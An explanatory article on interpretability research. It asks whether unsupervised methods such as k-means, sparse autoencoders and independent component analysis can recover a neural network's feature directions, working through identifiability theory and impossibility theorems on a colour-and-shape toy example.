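# Whether unsupervised methods can identify a neural network's feature directions

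## What are feature directions, and what would it mean to identify them?

A feature direction is a direction in a neural network's internal state along which the network represents one property of its input, such as whether a text is in French or whether it mentions a dog. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, look for these directions because knowing them would let researchers read a network's state as a list of properties and change one property at a time. Training doesn't record the directions, so researchers have to estimate them, often from the network's internal activity alone. An estimate that describes this activity well may not match the directions the network uses.

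### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer produces a list of $N$ numbers for each input, or for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model. This list is the activation $x$, a point in an $N$-dimensional space. Over many inputs, the activations at one layer form a cloud of points in that space.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Most work on finding features rests on the linear representation hypothesis, under which an activation is approximately a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

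$$x \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_M w_M$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, $f_j$ is the value of feature $j$ on this input (zero if the property is absent), and $w_j$ is its feature direction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept has such a direction, from a weak version, in which only some do. The weak version has good support. For example, researchers can shift a language model's behaviour in a chosen way by adding a single direction to its activations. The strong version is doubtful. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe language models whose activations for days and months lie on circles. No single direction captures a circle, although correlated one-dimensional features in a crowded layer could also produce one. The use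 of the word "feature" also varies. Barez and colleagues use it for the geometric structure itself, whatever its form, but only if that structure affects the model's behaviour.

A neuron is one coordinate of the activation. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties, so a feature does not always have a neuron to itself. One possible reason is that the feature directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes. If two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes, both neurons respond to both features, but a rotation separates the features without losing information.

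The other reason is superposition, the representation of more features than the layer has dimensions. A space of $N$ dimensions holds at most $N$ mutually perpendicular directions. If there are more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and measuring the activation along one direction also picks up traces of other features. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension, with directions $+1$ and $-1$, so the activation is $x = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is present, independently of the other, with probability $p$. A positive activation signals the first feature and a negative one the second. When both are present they cancel, and the activation is zero, as if neither were present. If $p$ is one per cent, this happens once in ten thousand inputs, and a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers about 99 per cent of the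 variance of each feature. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are.

Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present on any one input. Three directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, show the same tradeoff. The decoder exactly recovers a feature that occurs alone, but three equally strong features sum to zero. How much large language models rely on superposition is still uncertain. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition, because they can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

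### Searching without labels

The most direct way to look for a feature is to choose a property and test whether the network represents it. A researcher collects inputs with and without the property and fits a linear probe, a simple predictor of the property from the activation. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Gurnee and colleagues probed one family of language models for more than a hundred binary properties and found single neurons that detect French text or program code. This method can only test for properties that someone has thought of. A network may also represent others, some of which may have no ordinary name. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the property, since many properties can be read linearly even from networks with random, untrained weights.

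Unsupervised methods start from the cloud of activations and no list. One of the simplest is clustering, the division of points into groups by similarity, and its standard form is k-means. Given activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a chosen number of groups $K$, k-means looks for $K$ points $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ that solve

$$\min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{j} \, \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

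The inner minimum assigns each activation to its nearest $\mu_j$, and the double bars denote Euclidean length. At the optimum, each $\mu_j$ is the mean of the activations assigned to it, so it is called a centroid. The usual algorithm alternates between assigning activations and recomputing means until nothing changes.

A centroid describes an activation as a whole. Dictionary learning describes it as a sum of parts:

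$$\min_{D,\,z_1,\dots,z_n} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - D z_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z_i \rVert_0 \le k$$

The dictionary $D$ is a matrix with $N$ rows and $K$ columns. Each column, called an atom, is a candidate feature direction. The code $z_i$ is a list of $K$ coefficients, one for each atom, and the product $Dz_i$ is the sum of the atoms weighted by those coefficients. The expression $\lVert z_i \rVert_0$ counts the nonzero coefficients, so the constraint allows at most $k$ atoms for each activation. Usually $K$ is much larger than $N$, to leave room for features in superposition, and $k$ is much smaller than $K$.

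K-means is the special case of this problem in which every code contains a single one and zeros elsewhere. If the one is in position $j$, then $Dz_i$ is the $j$-th atom, and the best choice of $j$ is the atom nearest to $x_i$. The dictionary objective then becomes the k-means objective, with the atoms as centroids. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) treats several other methods as cases of the same problem. Principal component analysis requires perpendicular atoms, and non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative numbers in both the dictionary and the codes. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) likewise treats most unsupervised methods of concept extraction as the same factorisation, differing only in their constraints.

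The constraints matter a great deal, however, because choosing a method means making an assumption about the form in which the network stores its features. In k-means, the coefficient is fixed at one, so each atom can represent only a single point. If the coefficient can vary, an atom covers a whole line through the origin, which suits a property that comes in degrees. If two atoms can combine, a dictionary of 100 atoms offers 4,950 different pairs, whereas k-means with 100 centroids offers only 100 groups.

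### Sparse autoencoders

Classical algorithms for dictionary learning search for the best code of each activation separately, which is too slow for the very large numbers of activations that researchers collect from language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a small network that computes the code in one pass. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, write its two halves as

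$$z = \sigma\big(W(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b'$$

The encoder, on the left, subtracts an offset $b$ from the activation, multiplies the result by a matrix $W$, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most entries to zero. The decoder, on the right, rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x}$ from the atoms in $D$ and a second offset $b'$. Training adjusts $W$, $D$, $b$ and $b'$ by gradient descent. A latent is one unit of the code together with its atom. Shi and colleagues distinguish "latent" from "feature" because the method is supposed to establish whether a latent matches a feature of the network.

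In the original design, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and $\lambda$ sets the price of using them. A direct count of nonzero coefficients would express the aim better, but the count stays constant under almost every small change of the weights, so gradient descent gets no guidance from it. The L1 penalty, as this sum is known, has two side effects. An SAE could lower it without becoming any sparser by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the atoms in proportion, so researchers usually hold every atom at length one. Even then the coefficients come out too small. If an activation is exactly $t$ times one atom of length one, the coefficient $z$ that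 minimises $(t - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is $t - \lambda/2$ and not $t$ (for $t$ above $\lambda/2$).

The TopK variant drops the penalty. Its encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the sparsity directly and the coefficients do not shrink. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as common values of $k$. The dictionary can be far larger than $k$. One TopK SAE, trained on activations of OpenAI's GPT-4, had 16 million latents.

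### Ill-posed problems and identifiability

Computing an activation from its features is easy because it only requires adding up their directions. Recovering the features and directions from activations is an inverse problem, a type of problem that has long caused difficulty in physics and medical imaging. The standard terms for describing such problems come from the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, whose criteria *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) dates to 1902. A problem is well-posed if a solution exists for any data, is unique, and depends continuously on the data. Otherwise, it is ill-posed.

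Each failure has a simple example. A system of equations that contradict one another has no solution. A system with more unknowns than equations may have infinitely many, as *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (2025) points out. Continuity fails when recovering a function's rate of change from noisy measurements. An error of $0.001 \sin(2000\pi t)$ never exceeds 0.001 in size, but its rate of change reaches about 6.3.

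For feature directions, existence is the least serious problem. Real activations rarely have an exact sparse reconstruction, but researchers accept the best approximate one. Continuity matters more, since a slightly different sample of text should not produce a very different dictionary. Uniqueness is the main difficulty, because several dictionaries can fit the same activations equally well. *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (Almasy, 2009) describes a general remedy, which is to narrow the set of admissible solutions. This can often force a unique solution, but that solution is correct only if the narrowed set contains the true one.

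Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, up to harmless changes. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, apply this idea to concepts in neural networks. They assume that hidden concepts, drawn from an unknown distribution, generate the activations through an unknown mapping, and that the researcher chooses a class of possible distributions and mappings in advance. The concepts are identifiable within that class if any two members that produce the same distribution of activations also imply the same underlying concepts, apart from simple symmetries such as relabelling. The definition assumes unlimited data, so collecting more activations does not make unidentifiable concepts identifiable.

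Some ambiguity is unavoidable but harmless, because it leaves the lines along which the atoms lie unchanged. Reordering a dictionary's atoms along with the matching entries of the code doesn't change their weighted sum. Neither does doubling an atom's length and halving its coefficient. If coefficients can be negative, flipping the signs of both an atom and its coefficient also leaves the sum unchanged. ReLU and TopK SAEs don't have this sign ambiguity because their coefficients are never negative, and their dictionaries often contain pairs of atoms that point in nearly opposite directions.

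Ambiguity is harmful when it changes the lines along which the feature directions lie. One dictionary might have an atom for French and another for legal language, while a second dictionary might instead have a single atom for French legal language. Someone who inspected both dictionaries would get different accounts of what the network represents. The difference also matters in practice. Squires and Ravikumar observe that when the extracted concepts differ, the same edit to a concept changes the activation differently.

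### The true features, or the same features every time

"Identify" has two meanings in this literature, which Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) name separately in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. Structural identifiability means that a method recovers the hidden quantities that generated the data. Statistical identifiability means that a method gives the same answer, up to a simple transformation, whenever it reaches an optimum, even if that answer corresponds to nothing real.

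For SAEs, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello turn the statistical sense into a formula. Take two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data, with encoders $f$ and $f'$ and dictionaries $D$ and $D'$. The model is nearly identifiable if some reordering and sign change $\Pi$ brings both the codes and the dictionaries into agreement:

$$\lVert f(x) - \Pi f'(x) \rVert \le \epsilon_z \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert D - D'\Pi^{\mathsf T} \rVert \le \epsilon_D$$

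with the first inequality holding for essentially every activation $x$. The tolerances $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_D$ have to be small for this to mean much, since a generous enough tolerance would let almost any two dictionaries pass.

The statistical sense is useful because researchers can test it. Nobody has a list of a large language model's true features to check a dictionary against, but anyone with enough computing power can train an SAE twice with different random seeds and compare the resulting dictionaries. Agreement between runs, or run-to-run stability, is the practical counterpart of the formula. It is also necessary for identification in the structural sense, because two dictionaries that differ in more than order, sign and scale cannot both be the network's own set of features.

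A method can return the same answer every time and still fail to identify the feature directions. Principal component analysis always returns the same perpendicular axes, provided that no two axes carry equal variance. If a network's feature directions overlap, those axes are wrong because the true directions are not perpendicular.

### A toy data set: colour and shape

These distinctions are easier to test in a small artificial case where we know the truth. Suppose a network takes pictures of coloured shapes as input, and one of its layers has two dimensions. The first coordinate of the activation encodes colour, $+a$ for red and $-a$ for blue. The second encodes shape, $+b$ for a square and $-b$ for a circle. The positive numbers $a$ and $b$ set how far apart the layer places the two colours and the two shapes.

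There are then four possible activations: $(a, b)$ for a red square, $(a, -b)$ for a red circle, $(-a, b)$ for a blue square and $(-a, -b)$ for a blue circle. All four kinds of picture are equally common, and there is no noise. With $s = +1$ for red and $-1$ for blue, and $t = +1$ for a square and $-1$ for a circle, every activation has the form

$$x = s\,a\,(1, 0) + t\,b\,(0, 1)$$

The feature directions are $(1, 0)$ for colour and $(0, 1)$ for shape. They are perpendicular, and two features in two dimensions need no superposition. An unsupervised method receives the four points and their frequencies, but not the words "red" or "square". An analyst could describe the pictures with factored features, one for colour and one for shape, or with composed features, one for each combination such as "red square". The factored features are the true ones in this network by construction.

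## Why do activations alone not single out one set of directions?

Reconstruction tests a dictionary and its codes only through their product, and many different pairs have the same product. Write $n$ activations as the columns of a matrix $X$ and their codes as the columns of a matrix $Z$, and suppose that a dictionary $D$ rebuilds the activations exactly, so that $X = DZ$. Then for any invertible matrix $A$ with one row and one column per atom,

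$$X = DZ = (DA)(A^{-1}Z)$$

The columns of $DA$ are new atoms, each a linear combination of the old ones, and $A^{-1}Z$ holds the matching codes. Both dictionaries give the same reconstruction of every activation, so any errors are identical too.

Some choices of $A$ only reorder or rescale the atoms, which is harmless. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) adds a third harmless change, moving a constant from the codes into the offset. Every other choice of $A$ changes the lines along which the atoms lie. In a plane, any two non-parallel directions can reconstruct every activation exactly, as can any 1,000 linearly independent directions in a layer with 1,000 dimensions.

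Take the colour-and-shape network with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. Its true dictionary has the atoms $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. With

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

the new atoms are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and the codes change as follows.

| Picture | Activation | Code for atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Code for atoms (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (2, 1) | 2, 1 | 1.5, 0.5 |
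| Red circle | (2, −1) | 2, −1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Blue square | (−2, 1) | −2, 1 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| Blue circle | (−2, −1) | −2, −1 | −1.5, −0.5 |

Both dictionaries fit perfectly, but edits have different effects in each. Setting the first coefficient of a red square to zero in the true dictionary gives $(0, 1)$, a square with no colour. The same edit in the other dictionary gives $(0.5, -0.5)$, which is a weaker red and now lies on the circle side.

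Even a fixed dictionary does not determine the codes if it has more atoms than the activations have dimensions. For example, if the atoms are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, the activation $(2, 1)$ can be coded as either $2, 1, 0$ or $1, 0, 1$.

### Rotation in factor analysis

An analyst might hope to choose between dictionaries by looking at the statistics of the codes. In the table, the coefficients of the true dictionary are uncorrelated, while those of the other dictionary always share a sign. Requiring uncorrelated coefficients would therefore rule out the second dictionary. It would not rule out all the others. Rescale the true atoms to $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so that the coefficients are $s$ (colour) and $t$ (shape), each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. Rotating these coefficients by 45 degrees gives, up to sign,

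$$u = \frac{s + t}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s - t}{\sqrt{2}}$$

which are also uncorrelated and also have variance one. The same is true of every other rotation.

A stronger requirement is independence, meaning that the value of one coefficient gives no information about the others. Whether this settles the matter depends on how the coefficients are distributed. If they are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one, their joint density is

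$$p(z) = (2\pi)^{-K/2} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2\right)$$

The Gaussian density depends only on the length of $z$, which rotation doesn't change. The rotated coefficients are therefore also independent Gaussians, so the data can't distinguish one rotation from another. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) add a counting argument in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, and $N$ coordinates have only about $N^2/2$ distinct covariances, too few to fix the $N^2$ entries of a square dictionary.

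Psychologists encountered this problem in factor analysis, which explains many test scores by a few hidden factors. In *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, Rohe and Zeng (2020) describe an exam whose results can be approximated well by two factors. One pair of axes might look like linguistic and mathematical ability, but any rotated pair fits the scores equally well. Charles Spearman objected to rotation for this reason, and in 1956 Anderson and Rubin proved that all rotations fit equally well if the factors are Gaussian. Louis Leon Thurstone, who developed the method for several factors, rotated the axes anyway to find ones on which most coefficients were close to zero. The most popular procedure, Henry Kaiser's Varimax (1958), picks the rotation that maximises the variance of the squared coefficients.

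Rohe and Zeng defend the practice. Maxwell proved that the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that looks the same after every rotation, so data generated by non-Gaussian factors contain information about the factors' axes. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by the square of its variance, and it equals 3 for a Gaussian. If the factors are independent and their kurtosis is above 3, Varimax recovers them, given enough data. Any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time has kurtosis above 3, so factors this sparse meet the kurtosis condition.

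The coefficients for colour and shape, $s$ and $t$, both have kurtosis 1, whereas $u$ and $v$ have kurtosis 2. Varimax would therefore choose $u$ and $v$, which combine colour and shape and are the wrong answer for this network. The coefficient $u$ is positive for red squares, negative for blue circles and zero for the other two pictures, while $v$ separates red circles from blue squares.

### How independent component analysis chooses a rotation

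$u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is nonzero, the other is zero. Only $s$ and $t$ are independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this difference. It assumes that $x = Ds$, where $D$ is an unknown invertible matrix and the entries of $s$, called sources, are independent. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) states the central theorem, which Pierre Comon published in 1994: if no source is constant, the data determine $D$ up to the order and scale of its columns if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

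In the 1950s, Darmois and Skitovich proved that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. If two dictionaries both give independent codes for the same activations, each coefficient in the second code is a weighted sum of the coefficients in the first. A non-Gaussian coefficient in the first code can therefore contribute to only one coefficient in the second. A single Gaussian coefficient does not prevent the directions from being identified, because there is no second one to rotate it with.

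ICA can look for the combinations of coordinates that are furthest from Gaussian, since a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than its parts. In the toy network, the kurtosis of $s$ and $t$ differs from the Gaussian value of 3 by 2, while that of $u$ and $v$ differs by 1. ICA therefore returns colour and shape, which Varimax did not.

The theorem guarantees the right answer only if the network's features really are independent. Suppose that a second feature always equals the first plus an independent amount, $f_2 = f_1 + e$, and that neither $f_1$ nor $e$ is Gaussian. The activation is then

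$$x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 = f_1 (w_1 + w_2) + e\, w_2$$

With enough data, ICA returns the directions $w_1 + w_2$ and $w_2$ on every run, although the network's feature directions are $w_1$ and $w_2$. Features of text often occur together in similar ways, as French text and mentions of Paris do.

Superposition adds a second difficulty, because there are more sources than dimensions. Wang and Seigal report that if none of the sources is Gaussian, the data determine the directions, provided that no two of them lie on the same line. The values of the sources stay undetermined even when $D$ is known, as in the earlier example with three atoms. A single Gaussian source can make the directions ambiguous. In one of their examples, a plane contains the three directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, with a Gaussian source on the third. Replacing $(1, 1)$ with $(1, 2)$ and adjusting the sources produces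 the same distribution. For almost all choices of directions in $N$ dimensions, this ambiguity does not arise if there are at most $N(N-1)/2$ sources, which is 499,500 for a layer with 1,000 dimensions. Superposition therefore does not by itself make the directions unidentifiable, but the assumption that the sources are independent is harder to defend.

### Nonlinear mixtures

ICA also depends on the mixture being linear. If a network combines its features nonlinearly, the model becomes $x = g(s)$, where $g$ is a smooth invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that without further limits on $g$ there are always infinitely many solutions that differ by much more than order and scale.

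One way to produce them, due to Darmois, works for almost any data. Take people's height and weight, which are strongly correlated. Keep height as the first component. As the second, take each person's weight percentile among people of the same height:

$$y_2 = P(\text{weight} \le w \mid \text{height} = h)$$

At every height, $y_2$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two components are independent. Together they determine the original measurements. Starting from weight instead, or from any smooth combination of height and weight, gives a different independent pair. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, point out that the construction works even if the true sources were never independent. Finding independent components is therefore not evidence that they are the true sources.

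Gresele and colleagues describe another construction that brings back the rotation problem for sources of any smooth distribution. It stretches each source separately until it is Gaussian, rotates the result, and then reverses the stretching. Suppose two independent sources are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rotation is 45 degrees anticlockwise. The source values $(0.84, 0.50)$ become roughly $(1, 0)$ on the Gaussian scale, $(0.71, 0.71)$ after the rotation, and $(0.76, 0.76)$ at the end. If only the second source changes, so that the values are $(0.84, 0.84)$, the result is $(0.50, 0.92)$. Changing one source has changed both new components, yet over all the data these components are independent and evenly spread, like the sources. Having non-Gaussian sources solves the rotation problem in the linear case because a linear map can't make them Gaussian, but an unrestricted nonlinear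 map can.

### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

In the 2010s, machine learning researchers tried to solve a similar problem with neural networks under the name of disentanglement. They wanted a code for images in which each underlying factor, such as an object's colour or position, changes only one entry. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that data alone cannot guarantee such a code. Let $z$ have at least two independent entries and a probability density. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ from the range of $z$ to itself for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while

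$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \ne 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. In other words, changing any one entry of $z$ changes every entry of $f(z)$. The map in the example above is such a function.

The consequence for learning has the same form as the matrix argument. If $x = g(z)$, then also

$$x = (g \circ f^{-1})\big(f(z)\big)$$

and the second model produces exactly the same data from codes with exactly the same distribution. A method that sees only $x$ cannot tell which model is true. If its code is disentangled with respect to $z$, it is entangled with respect to $f(z)$.

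The theorem therefore shows that identifying one set of directions requires something besides the data. This could be an assumption about the codes, such as sparsity, or about the function that mixes them, or it could be extra information from auxiliary variables or interventions. The theorem doesn't rule out success with such an assumption. Locatello and colleagues explicitly say that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. The method then needs an assumption that selects particular solutions and that the data satisfy. The theorem is also compatible with networks having features. The toy network represents colour and shape along definite directions by construction, even though infinitely many dictionaries rebuild its activations.

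Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods of the time, all variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short random code and rebuilds the image from it. Each variant used a different penalty to encourage disentangled codes. They trained every method at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds on seven data sets, which makes 12,600 models. The factors behind the images were known, so they could score the codes against them, using six metrics. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent. The rest was due to the random seed, which often made enough difference for a model with a poor setting to outscore one with a good setting.

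Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably pick out the good models. Tuning on a labelled data set and transferring the settings to another worked little better. The transferred settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3 per cent of trials when the metric stayed the same, and in 54.9 per cent when the metric changed too. Even the labelled scores were an imperfect guide. The extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that the metrics did not always agree on what counts as disentangled.

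These results are consistent with the theorem, but it does not predict them. The theorem concerns what unlimited data can determine, and seeds can also matter because training stops at different imperfect solutions. The experiment covered one family of methods on small, mostly artificial images, with penalty strengths fixed in advance. It applies to feature directions by analogy. Nelson and colleagues liken the disagreement between SAEs trained on the same data to the earlier failures of disentanglement.

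Later researchers studied which added assumptions are enough for identifiability. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) traced the failure of earlier models to the fixed distribution they assumed for the codes, and used auxiliary variables to let that distribution vary. Others restricted the mixing function. In *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022), Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf proved that in three or more dimensions the sources are identifiable if the function preserves angles locally and at most one source is Gaussian, under mild conditions on the densities. They also proved that preserving volume is not enough, because a volume-preserving function can still mix the sources without changing their distribution.

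## Does a clustering problem have a correct answer?

A finite set of points can be partitioned into groups in only finitely many ways, and k-means assigns each partition a score, so at least one must have the lowest score. Several partitions could tie for lowest, but never infinitely many, whereas infinitely many dictionaries can fit the same data equally well. The colour-and-shape data are small enough to check for ties by hand.

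### The colour-and-shape data under k-means

With one picture of each kind, the data are the four points $(\pm a, \pm b)$, and there are seven ways to divide them into two groups.

| Split | Centroids | Cost | Cost if a = 2, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red against blue | (a, 0) and (−a, 0) | 4b² | 4 |
| Squares against circles | (0, b) and (0, −b) | 4a² | 16 |
| One picture against the other three (four ways) | for example (a, b) and (−a/3, −b/3) | 8(a² + b²)/3 | 13.3 |
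| Red square and blue circle against the other two | (0, 0) twice | 4(a² + b²) | 20 |

In the split by colour, each activation lies at a distance $b$ from its centroid, so the four squared distances add up to $4b^2$. In the split by shape, the distance is $a$ and the sum is $4a^2$. The other five splits never have the smallest sum. With $k = 2$, k-means therefore separates the colours if $a > b$ and the shapes if $b > a$. If $a = b$, these two splits tie.

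The network represents both properties in the same way, so the answer depends only on which one has the larger scale. That scale may make no difference to the network. Suppose $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. If we divide the first coordinate by four and multiply the next layer's weights on it by four, the network's outputs stay the same, but $a$ is now 0.5 and k-means splits by shape. Standardising the data, a common precaution, doesn't help, because dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation sets both $a$ and $b$ to 1, which produces the tie.

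The number of clusters, $k$, also matters. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the lowest cost is 20 for one cluster, 4 for two, 2 for three and 0 for four. With $k = 4$, each kind of picture has its own cluster, so the clusters are the composed features, such as "red square". With $k = 3$, the lowest-cost solution keeps the two pictures of one colour together and separates the two of the other colour. The cost is the same whichever colour stays together, so two solutions tie even though $a$ and $b$ differ.

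No value of $k$ makes k-means return the factored features this network uses, because colour and shape are two different partitions of the same pictures and k-means returns only one.

### Why two analyses of the same data can disagree

Symmetry in the data is one source of disagreement because it gives different clusterings the same objective value. More computing cannot break these ties.

Clusterings can also disagree because the usual algorithm can stop before it reaches the best solution. Let $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ again, and use two of the four activations as the starting centroids. If both are red, one is a square and the other a circle, so the algorithm puts the squares in one cluster and the circles in the other. The new centroids are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. Every activation is already assigned to its nearest centroid, so the algorithm stops with a sum of squared distances of 16, four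 times the minimum. Two of the six possible starting pairs lead to this local optimum, and the other four lead to the split by colour.

Here a few restarts would be enough to find the solution with the lower objective value, but there is no such guarantee for larger problems. *Universal NP-Hardness of Clustering under General Utilities* (2026) argues that any sufficiently expressive formulation of clustering includes cases where a best partition exists but is computationally intractable to find. There is also no general internal check that can certify a partition as the best without solving the same intractable search problem.

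Finally, the analysts may have solved different problems, because they chose different distances, objectives or numbers of clusters. *What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) gives an example in which legitimate definitions of a cluster disagree even though the data's distribution is fully known. The distribution is a mixture of five Gaussians in a plane, two of which have the same centre but different spreads. Its clusters could be the five components, the four peaks or, at a suitable threshold, three regions of high density. K-means with $k = 5$ gives another partition, which does not match the five components.

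The same happens with real text. Dasgupta and Ng (2010), in *Mining Clustering Dimensions*, looked for several two-way splits of the same documents. They used spectral clustering, which represents a split by a vector with one number per document and finds the best vector from the similarities between documents. They then looked for the best vector perpendicular to that one, and so on, keeping four splits per data set. In a collection of book and DVD reviews, one split separated books from DVDs, another subjective from objective reviews, and a third positive from negative ones. All the splits came from the same word counts, similarity measure and objective.

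On the toy data, this approach recovers both features if the analyst asks for two uncorrelated splits, because the best-scoring split that is uncorrelated with colour is the split by shape. But the analyst has to know to stop at two, since a third split would group the red squares with the blue circles, which corresponds to neither feature.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

General principles might narrow the choice of clustering method. Kleinberg's *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002) proposes three for a clustering function $f$, which takes the distances $d$ between $n$ points and returns a partition of the points. The function also determines the number of clusters.

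- Scale invariance: $f(\alpha d) = f(d)$ for every $\alpha > 0$, so a change from metres to feet makes no difference.
- Richness: for every partition of the points, there are some distances for which $f$ returns it.
- Consistency: if $f(d)$ is a certain partition, then $f$ returns the same partition after any change that shrinks or preserves distances within its clusters and stretches or preserves distances between them.

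Kleinberg proved that no function satisfies all three conditions if there are at least two points. A short proof uses the partition in which every point is its own cluster. By richness, some distances $d_0$ produce this partition. Any other distances $d$ can be multiplied by a number $\alpha$ so large that the smallest distance in $\alpha d$ exceeds the largest in $d_0$. Every distance is then larger in $\alpha d$ than in $d_0$, and no two points share a cluster, so consistency implies that $f(\alpha d)$ is the same partition. By scale invariance, so is $f(d)$. The function therefore puts every point in its own cluster whatever the distances are, which contradicts richness.

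Kleinberg also proves that a scale-invariant and consistent function can never return one partition for some distances and a subdivision of it for others. In the toy data, the four kinds of picture subdivide the two colours. So if such a function separates red from blue for some distances, it can never return the four kinds, however far apart they are.

Any two of the conditions can hold together, as Kleinberg showed with single linkage. This method starts with each point in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters whose nearest members are closest. Which condition fails depends on when the joining stops.

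| Method | Scale invariance | Richness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single linkage, stopping at k clusters | Yes | No | Yes |
| Single linkage, joining only up to a fixed distance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Single linkage, joining only up to a fixed fraction of the largest distance | Yes | Yes | No |
| K-means with fixed k | Yes | No | No |

K-means fails richness because it always returns $k$ clusters. It also fails consistency whenever $k$ is at least two. For example, suppose four points are at distance 1 from one another and a fifth is at distance 1.1 from each of them. K-means minimizes the total over clusters of the sum of squared pairwise distances divided by the number of points. With $k = 2$, the best solution puts the fifth point on its own and has a total of $6/4 = 1.5$. If the four points then form two tight pairs, with the pairs still at distance 1 from each other and the fifth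 point still at distance 1.1 from all four, no distance within the cluster of four has grown, so consistency requires the same clustering. That clustering now has a total of about 1.0, but putting one pair on its own and the other with the fifth point gives only about 0.8.

### Replies to the theorem

Most replies criticize consistency. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), describe a data set with six clear clusters that lie in three groups. If the groups move far apart while the distances within each group stay the same, three clusters become a better description than six. But the six clusters are no worse than before, so consistency forbids switching to three.

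They therefore restated the conditions for quality measures, which score a given partition of the data. Consistency then requires only that a favourable change not lower a partition's own score, though another partition may gain more and overtake it. The restated conditions are compatible. One measure that satisfies them picks a representative point for each cluster. For every other point, it divides the distance to the nearest representative by the distance to the second nearest, then averages these ratios. The k-means cost does not satisfy the conditions, because splitting clusters further can almost always reduce it. The costs of 20, 4, 2 and 0 in the toy data illustrate why it cannot be used to compare different values of $k$.

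This reply removes the contradiction but leaves open which measure to use. Ackerman and Ben-David present several that satisfy the conditions, based on different ideas of a good cluster, and these measures are not guaranteed to rank the same partition highest.

Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, in *Clustering Redemption Beyond the Impossibility of Kleinberg's Axioms* (2018), kept the function but required consistency only when the best number of clusters stays the same. They choose that number by the elbow method, which picks the $k$ at which the minimum cost falls by the largest factor compared with $k - 1$. Single linkage satisfies the revised conditions on all data, while k-means satisfies them only on data with clear clusters of similar size. Their theorem requires every point to be more than 5.3 times as far from any other cluster's centre as from its own, and no cluster to be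 more than 1.5 times as large as another. On many copies of the four toy activations with very little noise, the elbow method would choose $k = 4$, because the cost falls almost to zero there, and the result would be the composed features.

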